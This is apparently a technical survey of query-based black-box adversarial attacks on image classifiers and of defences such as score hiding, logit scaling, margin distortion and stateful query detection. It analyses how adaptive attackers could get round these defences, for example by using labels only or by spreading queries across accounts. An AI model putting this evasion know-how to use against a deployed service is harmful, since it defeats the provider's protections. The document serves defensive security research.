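The main experiment used two functions of 100 variables, a simple bowl and the Rosenbrock function, which has a long curved valley. Every method had 15 queries per step, and the gradient-based methods used five of them to choose the step size and the rest to estimate a direction. Averaged over ten runs, ZO-RankSGD performed about as well as a method that used exact function values, and better than SCOBO, which used only pairwise comparisons. However, ZO-RankSGD received a ranking of all the sampled inputs, which no image classifier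 provides, and a photograph has far more than 100 variables.

Learning only the best of m inputs helps much less. *Faster Convergence with Multiway Preferences* (Saha, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) proves that it reduces the number of rounds by at most a factor of log m, while m separate comparisons reduce it by a factor of m, up to a limit set by the number of variables. Choosing the best of 32 inputs therefore helps about as much as five comparisons, which is inefficient if every input requires a query.

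Two papers from December 2025 give explicit query bounds for rankings. The method in *Explicit and Non-asymptotic Query Complexities of Rank-Based Zeroth-order Algorithms…* (Ye, 2025) ranks N random changes, averages the best quarter and subtracts the average of the worst quarter. For smooth, strongly convex functions, its query bound matches that for exact values except for logarithmic factors. The second paper, *…Rank-Based Zeroth-order Algorithm on Stochastic Smooth Functions* (Ye, 2025), extends the method to noisy functions and gets the same bound as methods that use the noisy values themselves. This result assumes that the same random disturbance affects every input in a ranking, which would not hold for a service that added fresh noise to each answer.

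Both proofs assume that the top quarter of draws from a standard normal distribution lie above 2, but the top quarter starts at about 0.67, and only 2.3% of draws exceed 2. The printed constants therefore look wrong. Using a lower cutoff such as 0.5, which about 31% of draws exceed, would probably fix the proofs without changing how the bounds depend on d.

### What one bit costs at the boundary

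If the attacker is exactly on the boundary and the score is locally linear, a short calculation shows how many more queries a yes-or-no attack needs than a rank-based one. Bounds that leave out constants can't show whether it needs twice as many or fifty times as many.

HopSkipJumpAttack estimates a gradient from successes and failures at the boundary. Suppose the attacker tries n random Gaussian directions u there, with one query each. Let z be the component of u along the true gradient, in standard deviations. The change in the score is proportional to z, and a yes-or-no answer reveals only the sign of z.

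| Feedback | Weight given to each u | Average part along the gradient | Typical sideways error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | z | average of z² = 1 | √(d/n) |
| Yes or no | +1 or −1 | average of \|z\| = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 | √(d/n) |

The sideways error is the same in both rows because the squared weights average 1 in both, and the sideways part of each direction does not depend on z. When n is much smaller than d, almost all of the estimate is sideways error. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is then about √(n/d) with scores and 0.80 × √(n/d) with yes-or-no answers.

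Since the cosine grows with √n, the yes-or-no attacker can match the cosine from scores by using π/2, or about 1.57, times as many queries. With 100 directions and 150,528 colour values, the cosine is 0.026 with scores and 0.021 with yes-or-no answers, so the yes-or-no attacker needs about 157 queries to reach 0.026.

Using the scores more cleverly wouldn't make much difference. From n scores, the attacker can learn only the part of the gradient that lies in the span of the n directions tried, and the length of that part is about √(n/d) times that of the full gradient. This changes as n approaches d, because d exact scores completely determine a linear function's gradient, while d bits don't.

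Some score-based attacks lose this advantage. NES, as Ilyas and colleagues used it, makes 50 queries in 25 opposite pairs, so it gets information about only 25 directions. Fifty yes-or-no queries at the boundary give about as much information as scores along 32 directions. The opposite pairs cancel errors from curvature, but where the score is nearly linear, the yes-or-no attack gets the better estimate.

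The same calculation covers hypothetical attackers who can rank all n pictures. The table shows how many queries each type of attacker would need to match the estimate from scores.

| What the attacker knows about the n pictures | Queries, relative to scores |
|---|---|
| The score of each | 1 |
| Their complete order | 1.05 |
| Which are in the best and worst quarters | 1.24 |
| Which succeeded | 1.57 |
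| Which are in the best quarter | 2.48 |

The last figure is twice the one for both quarters, which agrees with Ye's finding that using the worst samples makes the method almost twice as fast. Even a complete ranking would take only a third fewer queries than yes-or-no answers.

### What the calculation leaves out

The factor of 1.57 applies only after the attacker has reached the boundary. The binary searches that return HopSkipJumpAttack to the boundary take about 8% of its first 5,000 queries. The attacker must also find a suitable step size by trial and error, because the answers don't show how steep the score is.

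A yes-or-no attacker probably needs more queries to reach a good part of the boundary, because it can't start a targeted attack from the redshank photograph. This may be why GSBA^K with full scores saved more queries, compared with TEA followed by CGBA-H, than a factor of 1.57 would explain.

Yes-or-no answers also quickly become less useful as the picture gets further from the boundary. The next table gives this distance as a multiple of the typical distance that one random change moves the picture towards or away from the boundary. Its figures are for an attacker that subtracts the average answer, as HopSkipJumpAttack does.

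| Distance from the boundary | Yes-or-no queries, relative to scores |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.57 |
| 1 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 69 |

At a distance of 3, about one answer in 740 differs from the rest, so nearly every query is wasted. Scores are equally useful at every distance, as long as the function stays linear. Yes-or-no answers become less useful with distance, and Chen and colleagues use their own bound on this decline to decide how precise the binary search must be.

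### Where a ranked list of classes can help

Near the boundary of a targeted attack, "sports car" and its strongest rival, say "redshank", are almost tied for first. A small change to the picture may swap them. The other classes are normally too far behind to change places, so a ranked top five gives the attacker the same bit of information as the top label alone.

HopSkipJumpAttack makes such small changes that this is nearly certain. If the picture is at an ℓ2 distance of 10 from the original, each random change has a length of about 0.00007 and typically moves the picture only 0.0000002 towards the boundary. The list could show more only if a third class were almost exactly tied with one of the other two.

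Away from the boundary for first place, the top label stays the same, but other places in the list may change. Each pair of neighbouring places has its own boundary, where the two classes swap. If "sports car" is close to passing "minivan" for third place, the attacker can test random changes and count how many put "sports car" ahead. This estimate needs the same 1.57 times as many queries as one made from scores. With k = 5, the attacker can use five boundaries, including the one where the target enters the list, instead of only the boundary for first place.

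The direction found this way may not be the one the attacker needs. It raises "sports car" relative to "minivan", but the steepest way to do that may be to lower "minivan", which leaves "redshank" as far ahead of "sports car" as before. Between the boundaries where labels swap ranks, small changes to the input don't change the list, so it tells the attacker no more about which direction to move than a single label would.

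Ranks are most likely to help when the target label is already in the top k for the original photograph. An attacker who wants the redshank classified as "dowitcher", which ResNet-50 ranks fourth, could start from that photograph and try to move the label up. Yes-or-no answers give no guidance from that starting point. But with k = 5, only 4 of the 999 possible targets are on the list, and they are probably among the easiest to reach.

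For the other 995, both attackers must start from a picture of the target class. The yes-or-no attacker can then stay on the boundary, where ranks add almost nothing. This fits the result for SignFlip, which kept the target in first place throughout and mostly beat attacks that also used the target's score.

### Convexity and smoothness

The 1.57 calculation applies to a single point and doesn't need convexity, but the guarantees of reaching the best solution do. The distance to a neural network's boundary, which varies with direction, can have many local minima that aren't the best solution. Without convexity, Tang et al. and Ye guarantee only that the method will approach a point where the gradient is close to zero, which may not be the best solution either.

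Exact values don't remove that danger, so the danger is not an argument for richer feedback in general. A ranked list could still help if the "sports car" region has a deep dent. A yes-or-no attacker has to follow the dent's edge, but an attacker with ranks could cut across it, through pictures in which "sports car" comes second or third, and still know that the target is close.

Smoothness can matter more than the kind of answer. *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (Kerger, 2026) shows that when a function isn't smooth, a deterministic method may need about d²/log d exact values to reach an accuracy at which about d gradients are enough. This result concerns the worst possible functions, and a trained network may be much easier. Still, the scores of many neural networks have sharp corners, so theorems for smooth functions describe them only approximately.

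### Noise and curvature

Random noise makes every kind of feedback less useful but doesn't necessarily change their relative value. If Gaussian noise enters the scores before the service picks a label, it weakens both estimates at the boundary by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 1.57. Noise with occasional huge errors could even favour yes-or-no answers, because one extreme score can distort an average far more than one wrong yes-or-no answer can.

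If the service instead reverses some yes-or-no answers at random, the number of queries the attacker needs rises quickly. When 75% of answers are correct, half of the useful signal is left and the attacker needs four times as many queries. The bound by Cai and colleagues grows in the same way as the share of correct answers approaches 50%.

Curvature causes an error that more queries can't remove. Chen and colleagues prove that the cosine between the average yes-or-no estimate and the true gradient is at least

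1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²)

where δ is the size of the changes, ‖∇S‖ is the length of the gradient, and L limits how fast the gradient changes. If Lδd is a tenth of ‖∇S‖, the cosine is at least 0.99. If the two are equal, the formula guarantees nothing. The changes therefore have to become smaller as pictures become larger, which forces the attacker to find the boundary more precisely.

Curvature causes fewer problems for attacks that use scores. When the attacker subtracts the scores of two opposite changes, the main effect of curvature cancels out. If the boundary curves so strongly that both changes fail, the two yes-or-no answers are the same, so their difference gives no information about the gradient. A ranked list has the same problem whenever both changes give the same order.

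### Ties among several classes

The argument that ranks add little at the boundary depends on only two classes being close to first place. If "sports car", "redshank" and "ruddy turnstone" are all nearly tied, a yes-or-no answer shows only whether "sports car" scored higher than both birds, while a ranked list shows how many of them it outscored.

The earlier calculation extends to this case, assuming that the tied classes' scores are equally steep and rise in unrelated directions, and that the attacker weights each change by the number of rivals the target beats. The attacker needs the following numbers of queries, compared with an attacker who sees the scores of all the tied classes.

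| Classes tied for first | Yes-or-no answers | Ranked list | Saved by the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.57 | 1.57 | none |
| 3 | 1.86 | 1.40 | 25% |
| 5 | 2.37 | 1.26 | 47% |

Such ties are more likely in targeted attacks. A picture is labelled "sports car" only if that class scores higher than every other, so several boundaries enclose the target region. The point in that region closest to the redshank photograph may lie where several of these boundaries meet. An untargeted attacker needs only one class to outscore "redshank", and the nearest place to cross is usually on a flat stretch of boundary where only two classes tie.

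Nobody appears to have measured how often targeted attacks on real classifiers end up in such corners. An attacker who sees only ranked lists could measure this by making larger random changes late in the attack and recording how often the class in third place changes.

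## Does returning less information protect a classifier?

A provider can hide scores, shorten the list of labels or return false scores, all of which make score-based attacks slower and less successful. But any service that classifies pictures has to return a label, and attacks that use only the top label work as well as before. Returning less information therefore protects a classifier only to the extent that label-only attacks need more queries than score-based ones, and the extra queries matter most if the provider is watching for them.

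### What services return today

The large commercial services return scores. Amazon's Rekognition returns up to 1,000 labels per picture, each with a confidence score, according to AWS's *DetectLabels* reference page. By default, it leaves out labels with a confidence below 55%, but the user can set this threshold anywhere from 0 to 100%. A user who asks for fewer labels gets those with the highest confidence. Amazon's service for classifiers that customers train themselves also returns labels with confidence scores and lets the user set a minimum, according to separate AWS documentation.

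Google Cloud's Vision service returns ten results by default, and users can change this number with the maxResults setting. Each label has a score from 0 to 1 and a second number for its relevance to the whole picture. Google documents a descending order for objects that the service locates within a picture but no order for labels. This hardly matters, because anyone who has the scores can sort the labels.

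Microsoft's service returns tags with confidence scores. Microsoft's *Image tagging* gives an example in which a photograph of a house gets the tag "grass" with a confidence of 0.9960499405860901. A longer example in *Image tagging (version 4.0)* lists the tags in descending order of confidence.

All three companies therefore offer top-k scores, and Amazon and Google let the user choose k. A default of ten labels or a 55% threshold doesn't stop an attacker who can change it. Suya and colleagues point out ordinary reasons for not returning every score: Google's labels come from a list of tens of thousands, most of those scores would be useless to customers, and a short list saves network traffic.

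Some labels also have equal scores. In an example from AWS, a picture of a tulip gets "flower", "plant" and "tulip", each with a confidence of 99.0562%. The order of these three labels is therefore meaningless, and a service that returned only one might return "plant".

### What each restriction takes away

The next table compares a provider's options with returning full scores.

| What the service returns | What an attacker loses | What honest users lose |
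|---|---|---|
| Top-k scores | The score of any target outside the top k | Scores for unlikely classes |
| Ranked top-k labels | The gaps between classes | A way to tell a confident answer from a guess |
| Top label alone | The target's rank when it isn't first | All alternatives, and all confidence scores |
| Rounded scores | Small changes in the scores | Fine distinctions between scores |
| Altered scores | A reliable guide to which changes help | Trustworthy confidence scores |

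Returning only the top five of 1,000 scores mainly hinders targeted attackers, who can no longer see the target class's score unless it is in the top five. Few honest users would miss the other 995, so the restriction hardly makes the classifier less useful to them.

Hiding the remaining scores hurts users more. A shop might accept automatic tags with scores above 90% and send the rest to a person, which it can't do with labels alone. Some systems also use the gap between the top two scores to spot pictures unlike anything in the training data.

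Returning only the top label instead of a ranked list probably adds little protection, because near the decision boundary an attacker usually learns no more from the ranked list than from the top label. The change also takes every alternative answer away from honest users.

As a compromise, a service can round its scores. With rounding to whole percentages, scores of 0.912 and 0.911 both appear as 91%, and the attacker misses the improvement. However, the displayed score still changes from 91% to 90% at an exact point. An attacker can treat that point like a decision boundary and record which random changes lead to the lower figure. By the calculation for yes-or-no answers, this takes about 1.57 times as many queries as exact scores would. Rounding to whole percentages creates up to 100 such boundaries, so one is often nearby.

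### Random Logit Scaling

Some defences keep the scores but make them misleading. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, multiply all of a network's raw outputs by a random positive number m before converting them to probabilities. They draw a new m for every query. If two classes have probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ, the service returns p′ᵢ and p′ⱼ, where

p′ᵢ / p′ⱼ = (pᵢ / pⱼ)^m

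A ratio above 1 stays above 1 for any positive m, so the order of all the classes stays the same. This invented example has three classes.

| Class | True score | Score with m = 0.5 | Score with m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redshank | 0.600 | 0.473 | 0.885 |
| Ruddy turnstone | 0.300 | 0.334 | 0.111 |
| Dowitcher | 0.100 | 0.193 | 0.004 |

An attacker who sends the same picture twice could see the score for "redshank" fall from 0.885 to 0.473 and mistake the drop for progress. Many attacks keep whichever picture has the best score so far. If one query has a very small m, later pictures that are real improvements may never score well enough to replace the picture from that query.

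Dashtbani and colleagues tested the defence on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a ResNet-50 classifier, a perturbation limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. Without the defence, Square Attack succeeded on every photograph after an average of 74 queries. With m between 0.5 and 10, its success rate fell to 59.6%, and with m between 0.5 and 1,000 it fell to 48.5%. The success rate of NES fell from 99.3% to 56.9% with the wider range. The classifier's accuracy stayed the same because the defence never changes the top label.

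Javeri and colleagues tested the narrower range on the same type of classifier with a limit of only 1,000 queries, and Square Attack succeeded 59.8% of the time. Allowing ten times as many queries seems to have made no difference, which is consistent with the attack either succeeding early or getting stuck.

The wider range hides the scores more than it scrambles them. About 99% of its multipliers are above 10, and a multiplier of 10 turns 2-to-1 odds between the top class and the runner-up into more than 1,000 to 1. The service then reports near certainty for almost every picture, so the attacker learns little more than they would from the top label alone.

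An attacker who knows about the defence can send each picture several times and average the answers. On CIFAR-10, with m between 0.5 and 10, averaging ten answers raised Square Attack's success rate from 40.5% to 55.5%, but used up to 10,000 queries instead of 1,000. With the wider range, the rate rose only from 36.3% to 42.5%.

Averaging may not be the best response. The multiplier scales every gap between raw outputs equally, so dividing one gap by another cancels it out. In the example, the gap between first and second place is 39% of the gap between first and third, whatever the value of m. That ratio reaches zero only when the top two classes tie. A service that returned three precise scores would therefore still reveal a usable measure of progress, and the averaging tests don't cover this weakness.

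Honest users get a different confidence score each time they send the same picture. On CIFAR-10, the average mismatch between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy rose from 2.7% to 4.0% with the narrower range and to 4.5% with the wider one.

### Dashed Line Defense

The main version of *Dashed Line Defense* changes the margin, the gap between the two highest raw outputs, according to a fixed rule designed to trap the attacker. The rule uses no randomness.

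The rule divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ. If r is the distance of the true margin from the bottom of its interval, b, the service shows one of two values:

high value = b + hτ + (1 − h)r

low value = b + hτ − hr

In the tests, τ was 6 and h was 0.3. The rule divides each interval into 50 narrow strips and alternates between the two formulas. A better picture shows a smaller margin on a "high" strip, as it should, but a larger one on a "low" strip. These are some values from the lowest interval, where b = 0.

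| True margin | Strip | Margin shown |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | low | 0.30 |
| 3.0 | high | 3.90 |
| 2.8 | low | 0.96 |
| 2.6 | low | 1.02 |
| 1.1 | low | 1.47 |

An attacker at 3.0 who finds a picture at 2.8 sees the margin fall from 3.90 to 0.96 and accepts the change. The pictures at 2.6 and 1.1 are closer to success, but both now look worse than the one at 2.8. The picture at 5.0 looks better, so the attacker may move further from success.

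The tests ran Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the classifiers got right, with a perturbation limit of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. On WideResNet-50, the attack's success rate fell from 98.4% to 27.7%. A theorem in the paper gives a far lower chance of success, even with unlimited queries, but it assumes that the attacker moves in small steps and that the true margin starts at τ or more. The measured rate suggests that real attacks often break these assumptions.

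The researchers also tried three tactics for an attacker who knows about the defence. Reversing direction whenever progress stopped barely helped. The most successful tactic, which was to accept some apparently worse pictures, but less and less often as the attack went on, raised the success rate to 39.1%. This is a poor estimate of the worst case, because the same tactic succeeded on only 41.9% of photographs when the classifier had no defence. The tactic itself weakens the attack almost as much as the defence does, and a better tactic could defeat the defence more often.

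The published implementation changes only the top class's score. The new margin stays above zero, so the order of the classes does not change, and neither do the gaps among the other classes. A targeted attacker could probably still use exact scores to move a target class such as "sports car" up to second place, and the false margin would affect the attack only at the end. The tests covered only untargeted attacks.

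The distortion can be large for honest users. A true margin of 5.9 means the top class is about 365 times as likely as the runner-up, but the service would show a margin of 0.03, which is almost a tie.

### Gradient Confusion

Javeri and colleagues choose false scores that point the attacker in the wrong direction. For each query, their defence calculates how the network's raw outputs respond to changes in the picture. It then searches for scores that make the gap between the top two classes appear to shrink in a direction far from the one that really shrinks it, while keeping the top label and limiting the total change to the scores. On ImageNet, it alters only 20 of the 1,000 scores, apart from a final rescaling.

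If the search changes which class comes first, the defence restores the original top class by swapping the two classes' scores. It doesn't correct the order of the remaining classes, so a ranked list can mislead an attacker as well as an honest user.

For ten ImageNet photographs, the average angle between the false and true directions ranged from 24.5° to 84.4°, with many near 50°. At 50°, about 28% of very small random changes appear to help when they hurt, or to hurt when they help. The other 72% still have the effect they appear to have, so the angle alone may not explain why so many attacks fail.

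Javeri and colleagues ran untargeted attacks with up to 1,000 queries per picture. On the ImageNet classifier ViT-B/16, Gradient Confusion cut Square Attack's success rate from 97.9% to 33.8%. An older defence called AAA cut it further, to 26.7%. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was 30.7% with Gradient Confusion, compared with 43.4% with AAA and 47.3% with Random Logit Scaling.

Against attackers who know of the defences, the results on ViT-B/16 were as follows.

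| Defence | Averaging ten answers | Reversing direction when stuck | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Confusion | 24.0% | 30.1% | 30.1% |
| Random Logit Scaling | 36.2% | 23.6% | 36.2% |
| AAA | 21.9% | 40.5% | 40.5% |

Gradient Confusion has the best worst-case result in this table, but both tactics did worse against it than the ordinary attack (33.8%). Averaging can't help, because the defence always gives the same answer to the same picture. A stronger test would use an attack designed for this defence.

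Gradient Confusion adds about 15% to the time the classifier needs for each picture and distorts the scores more than competing methods. The changes to all 1,000 probabilities add up to an average of 0.58 per picture, out of a possible 2, compared with 0.33 for Random Logit Scaling.

### The top label gives the attacker a way around

All three defences leave the top label unchanged. An attack that uses only that label gets the same answers with or without the defence, so its success rate stays the same. The papers acknowledge that the defences aren't designed to stop such attacks. Random Logit Scaling and Dashed Line Defense also preserve the ranking, so attacks can still use any information it contains.

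An attacker who knew about Random Logit Scaling would ignore the scores and use only the labels. The defence held Square Attack, which uses scores, to a 48.5% success rate within 10,000 queries on ResNet-50. DPAttack, which uses only labels, succeeded on 97.5% of photographs within 1,000 queries on the same type of classifier, with the same perturbation limit of 0.05. The two tests used different photographs, but the gap is much too large for that to matter.

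The defence gains the difference in queries between the best attack that uses scores and the best attack that doesn't. For an untargeted attack on an ordinary classifier, that may be only a few hundred queries. Dashtbani and colleagues argue that label-only attacks need thousands of queries while score-based attacks need dozens, but the newest label-only methods have closed much of this gap. Targeted attacks still benefit more from scores, so score defences may be more useful against them, but checking this requires tests of targeted attacks.

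### Looking for series of similar queries

A provider can also monitor the queries. A black-box attack sends many nearly identical pictures, which few honest users do. Stateful detection records past queries and looks for runs of similar pictures. The provider can then block the account or investigate.

Detecting attacks by similarity alone causes false alarms. A security camera also sends a long series of similar pictures, because the background stays the same. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) therefore proposes checking for similarity first and then looking at how the classifier's scores change over time.

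The similarity check compares small, randomly chosen parts of each picture with parts of earlier ones. It adds secret randomness so that an attacker can't easily predict which pictures will match. Once a series has at least 15 similar pictures, the detector tracks the score of the class that the classifier ranked first for the first picture. This score tends to drift during an attack, because each query depends on earlier answers, but it should vary without a pattern for camera pictures. The detector uses the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test, to distinguish the two cases.

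The detector reads these scores inside the service. A provider can hide them from users and still use them to catch attacks.

Lee and colleagues tested five attacks, including Boundary Attack, HopSkipJumpAttack and Square Attack. They mixed the first 50 queries of each attack sequence with ordinary pictures and camera stills. On average, the detector identified attack sequences within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. It detected essentially all the attack queries on both datasets.

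The average false-positive rate was 0.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 on ImageNet, compared with 0.31 and 0.42 for an older detector, Blacklight, at its recommended settings. Lee and colleagues define this rate as the share of flagged queries that were harmless, so it depends on how common attacks are. The term usually means the share of harmless queries that get flagged. Suppose a detector flags every attack query and one harmless picture in 1,000. If a service receives a million harmless pictures and one attack of 1,000 queries, about half of the flagged pictures will be harmless. With ten such attacks, the share falls to about 9% for the same detector.

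A separate test used complete series of 50 pictures. The detector flagged all 100 attack series on each dataset and none of the 300 harmless ones, which included 100 series of camera stills. Blacklight, at its recommended settings, flagged almost every camera series.

### Why detection makes the query count matter

A query costs the attacker a fraction of a cent, so an attack that needs ten times as many queries is often still affordable if the provider doesn't try to detect it. When the provider does, the number of queries can decide whether the attack finishes. If the provider blocks an attacker after 45 queries, an untargeted attack that needs 30 still succeeds, but a targeted attack that needs 20,000 is blocked long before it finishes. Hiding scores is therefore more useful when combined with detection, because each extra query the attacker needs gives the detector another chance.

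Detection does little against the fastest attacks. DPAttack succeeded on 55% of photographs within 50 queries. Attacks that rely on surrogate models can finish in two or three queries, before there is a series of queries to detect.

The main objection is that attackers can adapt. They can spread their queries over several accounts, mix them with ordinary pictures, or alter the queries to look less alike. If every account lasted 45 queries, an attack of 1,000 queries would need 23 accounts. A detector that compares pictures across all accounts makes spreading less useful but has more legitimate traffic to search through.

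Lee and colleagues tested one published method of disguising queries, using 20 pictures from each dataset. No attack succeeded within 50,000 queries against their similarity check, because the changes needed to avoid a match also ruined the attack. Against Blacklight on ImageNet, disguised versions of two attacks succeeded 35% and 55% of the time. The results are encouraging, but the disguising method was not designed for the new detector, and an attacker who studied both of the detector's checks might do better.

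### How to test a restriction

How well AAA appears to work depends on the attack used to test it. One version makes the margin appear to rise whenever it really falls. Against an ordinary Square Attack, it kept an ImageNet classifier called RegNet-Y 79.9% accurate, the best result of any defence tested in *Dashed Line Defense*. When the attacker switched between seeking smaller and larger margins each time progress stalled, accuracy fell to 17.5%.

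A provider should therefore test its defence with attacks that take the defence into account, and with the best attack that needs only yes-or-no answers, even if the service returns much more. Suya and colleagues recommend the second test for research on top-k scores, where a label-only attack mostly beat the attacks built for the richer output. The same reasoning applies to a defence, since an attacker can ignore any part of an answer.

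The provider should test score-based and label-only attacks under the same conditions and include targeted attacks. If the service uses stateful detection, the query budget should reflect how many queries an attacker can send before the service blocks them. Suppose a score defence cuts the success rate of score-based attacks from 100% to 40%, but a label-only attack reaches 90% within the same budget. The provider should report 90% as the attacker's success rate and weigh the ten-point reduction against the loss of confidence scores for honest users.
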